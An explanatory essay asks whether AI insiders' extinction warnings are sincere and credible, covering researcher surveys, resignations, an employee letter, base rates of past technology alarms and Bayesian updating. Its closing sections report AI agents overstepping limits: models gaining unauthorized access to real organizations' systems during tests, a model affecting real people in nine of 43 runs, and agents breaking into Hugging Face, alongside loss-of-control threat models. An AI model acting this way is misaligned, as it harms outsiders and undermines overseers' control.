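In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that at some stage we should have "to expect the machines to take control." In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, explained how this might happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence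 would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Good was mostly enthusiastic at the time. He began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he expected one before 2000. According to James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction."

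The founders of the leading companies also expressed the fear early. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century." In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with several colleagues while at Google in 2016. That paper was much milder. It avoided talk of extinction and discussed accidents such as a cleaning robot finding a way to earn its reward without cleaning.

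This history shows that companies didn't invent the danger to sell chatbots, but founders can benefit from warnings even before they have a product. Elon Musk, who feared what Google might do with DeepMind, pledged money to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference on superintelligent machines. Concern about AI could help a start-up raise money from people like them. A long-held fear can also be mistaken, and Good's forecast was wrong by decades.

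Executives' statements as their companies grew don't fit the simple explanation that the warnings are a sales tactic. In late 2023 Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on AI's future did not mention the possibility. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay a month later, while Anthropic was raising money. Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, whose companies also had much to gain from AI, had dismissed the danger outright. If talk of extinction reliably attracted investors, these executives would probably have used it more. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning loudly again in 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares.

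### Hinton, Bengio and the surveys of researchers

Warnings are more credible when they come from people who don't depend on an AI company's share price. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate," and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were on the horizon. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the more than 50,000 people who signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public supported it.

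Hinton and Bengio have some incentive to issue warnings, which bring them large audiences. Bengio also runs a nonprofit, LawZero, that raises donations to develop safer AI. But these rewards are small compared with a stake in a trillion-dollar company. A bigger difficulty is that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, thinks they are wrong. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01 percent. LeCun spent years at Meta and has since started an AI company, so he has a commercial interest too.

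Surveys avoid the problem of choosing which famous scientist to believe. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the best-known series since 2016. Her team asks researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Disempowerment includes outcomes in which people survive, so the answers are estimates of existential risk, and newspapers that report them as the chance that AI kills everyone overstate them.

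*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents were randomly assigned different versions of a question about existential risk from AI, and 1,321 answered the general version, which set no deadline. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to Kauk (2026), who later put the same question to AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The mean was higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, so there was little consensus.

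Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10 percent response rate. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The median on the general question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. The survey probably underrepresented the frontier companies, which now publish less of their research.

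Nine in ten researchers didn't reply, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell ignored her invitation to an earlier round because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that such surveys attract junior researchers and people eager to make themselves heard. Another computer scientist, Thomas Dietterich, doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk.

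Grace used 2023 data in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer the complaint about bias. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the team paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they were asked about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI did not produce the result.

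That answers Mitchell well, but it also supports Dietterich's view. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers may be little more than guesses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are useful mainly because they refute the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

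Researchers can also think the probability of extinction is worryingly high without making it their chief concern. When another team asked 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named an existential risk. That survey had a response rate of 4 percent, even lower than Grace's. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone may think extinction has a 5 percent chance and misinformation is certain.

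A smaller, more recent poll also found that many AI researchers were worried, but that they disagreed about the risk. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found this very plausible, 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible and 7.8 percent rejected it entirely. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

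The most careful recent forecasts come from a standing panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. In May and June 2026 the institute asked for the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
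|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers support the view that the danger deserves serious attention. An engineer who saw a 5 percent chance of a dam bursting would be right to warn the town below, even though the dam would probably hold. But the numbers don't support the timetable of the most alarmed insiders. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gave only half that chance to a much smaller catastrophe happening by 2050. Either Hubinger knows something the panel doesn't, or people inside the companies have talked one another into higher estimates.

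### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to build such AI first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

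According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe, while the marketing argument usually implies that they exaggerate it. He is one witness and nobody can check the conversations, but he had no obvious reason to flatter employers he was denouncing.

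Two Anthropic colleagues backed him publicly. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it act as people intend, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly, wrote that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad in the next few years. He added that Anthropic's more senior employees were generally more worried.

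Marks's remark is consistent with both sincerity and salesmanship, because senior staff see more of the unreleased models but also tend to own more shares. Hubinger's is harder to explain as salesmanship, because telling the public that your employer has no plan for its most important problem is unlikely to attract investors two months before its stock market listing.

All of this is evidence about how dangerous AI is only to the extent that we trust the judgment of people who work on it. A journalist at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon needed to supply more information and "receipts." Axios took the warnings seriously but called them vague and impossible to validate. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was slightly more specific about timing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful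 risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that number absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented among them. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

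### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on July 28, six weeks before Coxon resigned. The employees wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. This is the argument Good made in 1965, and the employees making it now think they may soon build the machine he described.

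The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to create the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei, who had not signed the 2023 pause letter, signed this one, as did Coxon, Hubinger, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter drew many signatures partly because its request was modest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised it for not spelling out the existential threats, since this let people sign without agreeing on them. Some signatories had doubts about even the request itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked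 reaction in a crisis. The letter therefore shows that many employees think losing control of AI is a real possibility, not that all 1,171 signatories predict it.

Signing the letter also took little courage at some companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories on the evening of the letter's release, when 1,134 people had signed. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Still, 267 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble.

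In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, The Hill reported. When such agreements are common, an employee's silence doesn't show a lack of concern.

### What people gave up

People can easily give warnings they don't believe, so those who want to know whether a warning is sincere often look for costly signals. These are acts that are evidence of belief because someone who was pretending would lose too much by doing them. Such an act is weak evidence if a pretender would also gain enough from it to make up for the loss, so we have to ask what the person gained as well as what they lost.

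Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its employees don't get to keep any shares until they have worked there for six. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Had he stayed, he would have received his first shares at about the time the company went public. The Next Web adds that he was leaving the AI industry altogether, which will probably cost him more over a career than losing the shares.

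Some facts weaken the evidence that Coxon was sincere. He gave up pay that he had not yet earned, as many people do when they leave a job early, and he still owns shares in OpenAI. If critics are right that warnings raise the value of the whole industry, his own could have made him richer. His post also made him famous, drawing more than 115 million views within about a day. But someone who cared mainly about money would have waited two months and then resigned just as publicly.

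Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the rule after journalists exposed it, so he kept the shares. He could not have counted on that when he refused, so his choice is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

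Sincerity is not evidence that a warning is right. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping sincerely believed that Judgment Day would come on May 21, and spent their savings on advertisements announcing it.

Companies can also give evidence that they believe their warnings by doing things that could hurt their business. Anthropic has offered to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to its systems as its employees. Until somebody accepts, the offer does Anthropic little harm, and it could even help by reassuring customers and regulators. It becomes risky if evaluators can choose what to examine and publish embarrassing findings without the company's approval. OpenAI accepted some of that risk when it invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. The groups found that about 700 agents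 had joined the attack, and newspapers around the world reported the number. If Anthropic can choose the evaluators, limit what they see or edit what they publish, its offer is much weaker evidence of what its executives believe.

### Why do they keep building it?

The most damaging objection to the companies' sincerity is that they haven't stopped. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent, as *The Economics of p(doom)* notes, yet they continue to develop AI at full speed. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes the same contradiction in two weeks of June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published papers calling for a global slowdown but also released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools to attract more users, and confidentially filed for IPOs. OpenAI later postponed its IPO.

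The companies reply that if they stopped alone, competitors who might be less careful would take the lead. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote in a comment on the employees' letter that going slower would help, but nobody is willing to stop alone. The Next Web calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy.

This reply does show how the companies could be sincere. An executive might be sure that AI is dangerous and that others will build it anyway. Quitting would not make that executive any safer, while staying could bring influence and a fortune. Even a selfish person who believed the warnings might stay, and so might an idealist who hoped to make the technology safer. Because executives would keep building AI whether or not they believed the warnings, their doing so is little evidence either way.

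The reply justifies what they do only if a careful company reduces the danger by more than its presence increases it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and the company's safety research and example would cut it by one percentage point. If the company's models also lead rivals to move faster, and this adds two points, the chance rises to 21 percent, however good the company's intentions.

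Nobody can measure those effects, but the industry's history is discouraging. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Several of their leading researchers then decided that OpenAI was not careful enough and left to start Anthropic. Both companies were supposed to make AI development safer, but they also added two strong competitors to the race.

The reply also leaves out the options between stopping and racing. A company can keep up with its rivals and still delay a particular model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It is hard to see how free offers to developers in June 2026 made anyone safer, except by bringing in money for research. The reply is a better explanation of why a company trains powerful models than of why it markets them so energetically.

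Some insiders reject the reply. Coxon called accepting the race an arrogant gamble that requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, in posts that appear in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American companies more feasible, but he was less hopeful about preventing a global race. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Nanda said he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe that his own work directly reduced the risk. That reason for staying is narrower than the companies' reason for building AI, and it is easier to defend for a safety researcher than for someone who makes models more powerful.

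A company that is afraid of its own technology could promise to stop under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic once made a unilateral commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic abandoned that commitment in February 2026. Anyone who accepts the argument about rivals will find this reasonable, since a promise that binds only the most cautious company may just remove that company from the race. But keeping the promise would have meant a real sacrifice, so it was one of the few ways Anthropic could have shown that its fear would sometimes outweigh its wish to stay ahead.

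## How well past fears predict the outcome for AI

Sincere people can be wrong, and the panic argument offers a quick way to estimate how often. The starting estimate for AI is the share of earlier alarms about technology that proved right. This share is a base rate, meaning how often something was true in similar past cases. Most coughs come from colds, for example, so a doctor assumes a cold unless something about the patient suggests pneumonia.

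This works because doctors have seen millions of coughs. But nobody has a full list of technology alarms, and people disagree about which ones the AI alarm resembles.

### Media, industry and the end of the world

Critics usually compare AI with new media such as radio, comic books and video games. People feared that these would corrupt or addict their users, and most of those fears look overblown now. But even for the internet, the critics' favorite example, the share of fears that came true isn't very low. Of ten fears about the internet, from pornography in 1995 to teenagers' mental health today, four were exaggerated or false, three were right or too mild, and three are still disputed. Someone who picked ten other fears would get a different result.

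AI could also belong with industrial hazards such as asbestos and leaded gasoline. Warnings about these products concerned physical harm, often to people who had never chosen to use them, and many proved right. Losing control of an AI model seems more like a chemical leak than like the harms people once feared from comic books.

We could instead count only predictions that technology would end civilization, none of which has come true. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor finds that such predictions are more recent than most people assume. Trains, mass production and electric light did not make the public expect the end of the world. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that industry would run out of coal, but hardly anyone else did. Fear of technology ending civilization became popular only after the First World War, when people saw what industrial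 weapons could do. Later, people feared nuclear war, radioactive "cobalt bombs," nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

Before AI, people feared that about eight new technologies would end the world, so the common remark that they greet every new technology this way is false. None of the eight did, but that doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a rate from few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10 percent. This result shows how little eight cases can prove, but it isn't a sound estimate of the chance that AI will end civilization, because the formula starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely.

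Several of the eight aren't clear failures either. Predictions about nuclear winter are untested because there hasn't been a nuclear war. Landau-Taylor writes that industry solved the pollution problem with scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills, but that most wealthy countries had to mandate them. The bombing that politicians feared in the 1930s did happen, though it didn't wipe out civilization as they expected. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population.

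Landau-Taylor's account of how these fears spread is more useful than the tally. Intellectuals first show that something could destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two. Activists and novelists drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, even though no one has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks people who warn about AI make the same unjustified leap from "possible" to "soon." But he also says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, so the history can't replace an examination of AI itself.

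### The search for false alarms

The most careful attempt to count false alarms covers industrial and health hazards. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), two researchers searched for such cases themselves.

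Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation," and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of publications. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence," meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

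Only four cases passed both tests:

- In 1971 the U.S. Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to return, and the blight stayed away.
- In 1976 the U.S. government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
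- The U.S. Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. For example, a federal program found that acid rain had damaged spruce and fir at high altitudes, although critics had written that it did little or no harm to American forests. Hansen and Tickner thought the science was still unsettled in another third, including whether mobile phones cause brain cancer. Most of the rest were alarms that regulators had never acted on, or cases in which the critics had looked at only one of several risks.

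Four out of 88 is about 4.5 percent, but this doesn't show that 95 percent of all alarms are justified, because the 88 included only alarms that critics had dismissed. The first test also excludes some of the best-known mistakes. For example, the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner did not count it because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. By the same rule, a groundless fear of AI would count as a false alarm only if a government had regulated AI because of it.

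Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" therefore goes further than their evidence. They did show that people who compile lists of false alarms often include real dangers. They suspect that some of this was deliberate, because companies had recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products. Those companies had a commercial motive to play down warnings, whereas critics of AI warnings say that AI companies gain from promoting them.

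The swine flu case also shows the risk of relying on a base rate drawn from too few cases to know whether the pattern is real. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one of them died after a forced march. Officials reasoned that a major epidemic had followed every earlier new strain, and that the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an 11-year cycle, with the next due in 1977. The government spent $135 million on vaccine and inoculated 40 million people, and the vaccine killed some of them.

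One member of the advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others objected that distribution would then take too long and people would die waiting. Much of the disagreement over AI is similar. Some people want stronger evidence before governments act, and others think that evidence will arrive too late to be useful.

### Which alarms people remember

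Three things distort any list of past panics, and all of them make warnings look less reliable than they were.

Lists of panics leave out the warnings that came true, because nobody now thinks of them as panics. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not fully ban asbestos until 1999. Public health scientists objected to leaded gasoline at a conference in Washington in 1925, where an executive of the company that sold the lead additive called it an apparent gift of God. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. A European Environment Agency report has a chapter on lead, but articles about technopanics rarely mention it.

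A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to a treaty to phase out the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering, and someone too young to remember the treaty could easily think the danger was never real. Scientists understand the chemistry well enough to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can do for the year 2000 repairs. A team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world that had kept using CFCs and found that it would lose about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. No comparable simulation exists for AI. If safety research prevents a disaster, skeptics will be able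 to say there was never any danger, and it will be hard to prove them wrong.

The last distortion affects only warnings of extinction. If a threat killed everyone on 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets, historians on the other 500 would all report that prophecies of doom had always failed. They would report the same thing if the threat had been harmless, so they couldn't use that record to tell whether it was dangerous.

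This excuses fewer failed predictions than it may seem to. Forecasters of worldwide famine in the 1970s expected many people to die, but not everyone, so survivors could have confirmed a correct forecast. People would also have survived to record smaller disasters, and if new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some of them to have killed a tenth of humanity. None has.

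### Coffee and halibut

In 2024, someone posted a thread on X about people who once feared coffee, implying that the fear of AI would one day look just as silly. Scott Alexander parodied this "coffeepocalypse" argument on Astral Codex Ten by arguing that because someone once wrongly believed that halibut were not fish, AI is also a kind of fish.

Alexander then looked for a better argument behind the bad one. He considered that people might mean most technologies turn out fine, but he objected that they make the same argument about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. They might mean that the world has never ended, but the usual examples weren't predictions that everyone would die, and some prophecies of mass death have come true. Or the story about coffee might be meant to remind listeners of many other panics. Alexander replied that someone else could cite tobacco, leaded gasoline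 and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. The reminder helps only if panic is more common than neglect, and he thought that nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible to show.

Alexander also asks how the speaker found the example. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. A war's outcome depends on perhaps a hundred such factors, and each side will be ahead on some of them. The tanks are slight evidence if the speaker picked a factor at random, and almost none if the speaker went looking for facts that favor Russia. People who bring up coffee have usually gone looking for a fear that came to nothing.

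Alexander admits that his own side does this too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could produce it. Alexander had found that persuasive, but it shows only that experts have been wrong at least once about what is impossible.

Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Kings worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that coffeehouses did help revolutionaries organize. *The doomers were right*, by the blogger algon33, lists more fears that came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people memorize less. Most of us don't mind that few people recite epic poems anymore, so we call the fear about books exaggerated even though the prediction was correct.

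The best reply to Alexander is that the serious version of the panic argument rests on more than one example. Thierer and Orben offer many cases and explain why panics recur. Repeated panics don't prove that a new danger isn't real, but they make the warning poor evidence of it, just as a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire.

The comparison has a limit, though. Ignoring an unreliable detector leaves the chance of fire where it was before the noise, not at zero.

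A rule can also be right nearly every time and still be useless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, discusses another of Alexander's examples, a security guard in a building that hardly anyone robs. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind. A guard who assumes every noise is the wind and stops checking will be right almost every night, but will miss the robbers, who are the only reason to employ a guard.

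### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with evidence about the case at hand. In its odds form, it is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the alarm were right, divided by how probable it would be if the alarm were wrong. If 1 alarm in 20 was right, the odds start at 1 to 19, a 5 percent chance. New evidence that is four times as likely when an alarm is right as when it is wrong raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17 percent.

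These numbers are only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on both of them:

| Share of past alarms that were right | After evidence 4 times likelier if the alarm is right | After evidence 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 51% |
| 1 in 3 | 67% | 91% |

Someone who compares AI with comic books and someone who compares it with asbestos can therefore agree about all the new evidence and still disagree widely about how likely the alarm is to be right. People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each four times as likely if the alarm is right as if it is wrong, would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability that it is right from 5 percent to 46 percent. If both findings have the same cause, the second adds little to the first.

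The rule also shows how much credibility people should lose when something they warn of doesn't happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* imagines a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine, and the doctor then warns against a higher dose. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor will keep being wrong until the patient reaches the dangerous one.

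In the same essay, Astral Codex Ten uses the example of sending weapons to Ukraine, starting with even odds between two theories: each new weapon carries a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike, or it carries none. After three weapons and no strike, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. After ten, it falls to 45 percent. But if the first theory were that each weapon carried a 50 percent chance, three weapons without a strike would lower its probability to 11 percent. Similarly, when a new AI model proves harmless, people who said that it might be dangerous should lose little credibility, and far less than people who said that it probably would be.

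### AI and the internet compared

The internet is a good base case for AI only if the two alarms were alike, and they differ in several ways.

| | The internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Mostly politicians, journalists and campaigners | Company heads, their employees and leading scientists, as well as outsiders |
| What they predicted | Pornography, predators, fraud, sabotage | Misuse, job losses, loss of control, extinction |
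| Whether people could reverse it | Mostly, through new laws and better products | Often, but not extinction |
| Evidence at the time | Poor counts and a few cases | Tests of the systems and real break-ins, but no disaster |
| How sellers described the product | As close to utopia | As hugely beneficial and possibly catastrophic |

The senators who denounced the internet in 1995 mostly knew little about it, whereas many of the people who warn about AI have built it. That makes the AI warnings more credible, but insiders such as Robert Metcalfe got the internet wrong too. Experts tend to be more reliable about how a system works now than about what it will do to the world.

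Some harms are easier to reverse than others. Courts and legislatures could correct many of the internet's harms, though nobody can make leaked medical records secret again. A company can stop selling a dangerous AI model, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall every copy. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. That is a reason to act at a lower probability than for reversible harms, though it doesn't make extinction more likely.

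The sellers of the internet and AI also talked about them very differently. In 1997 the telephone company MCI ran a television commercial saying that there was no race, gender or age on the internet, only minds. Wired promised a 25-year boom that same year. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had already declared cyberspace independent of governments and hoped that it would be more humane and fair than the world they had made. Investors poured money into internet companies, though no one running one suggested that the internet might kill them. AI companies also make utopian promises and run cheerful commercials, but their leaders talk about catastrophe too. The 1990s show that a technology can attract a fortune without such talk, so the AI warnings call for an explanation other than ordinary salesmanship.

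### What AI systems did in 2026

Rimm's study, the most famous evidence against the internet, counted files, whereas the evidence about AI includes things AI systems have done.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems, all during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but less so than the size of the scan suggests, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts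 received a closer review, which Anthropic used Claude to carry out.

A model that has been told it is in a simulation may be doing the task it was given, so these incidents are better evidence of skill and careless testing than of hostile aims. They also share a cause, so under Bayes' rule they count as closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to dismiss. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. OpenAI's agents had broken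 into Hugging Face in July.

People disagree about what the incidents mean. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints about the company from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic wrote a letter to Congress blaming its incidents on a misconfiguration, not "misaligned goals," and later retreated from it. A company that wanted its models to sound frightening would have had little reason to write that letter.

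The incidents show that models can exceed their instructions and harm outsiders, which is an early step in most accounts of how people could lose control of AI. None of them came close to causing human extinction. In 1995 nobody had comparable evidence that the internet would cause the harms its critics feared.

### METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, the model that OpenAI withheld in 2019, could do only tasks that take a person about two seconds, according to Understanding AI.

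Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can replace an employee for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests favor neat tasks and that real work is much messier. He relies on figures from inside the companies.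 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a horizon of around three hours, not 27. But that success rate had doubled from 23 percent in March, seven months earlier, so Naam's objection gives more reason to doubt the 27-hour figure than to doubt that the models are improving.

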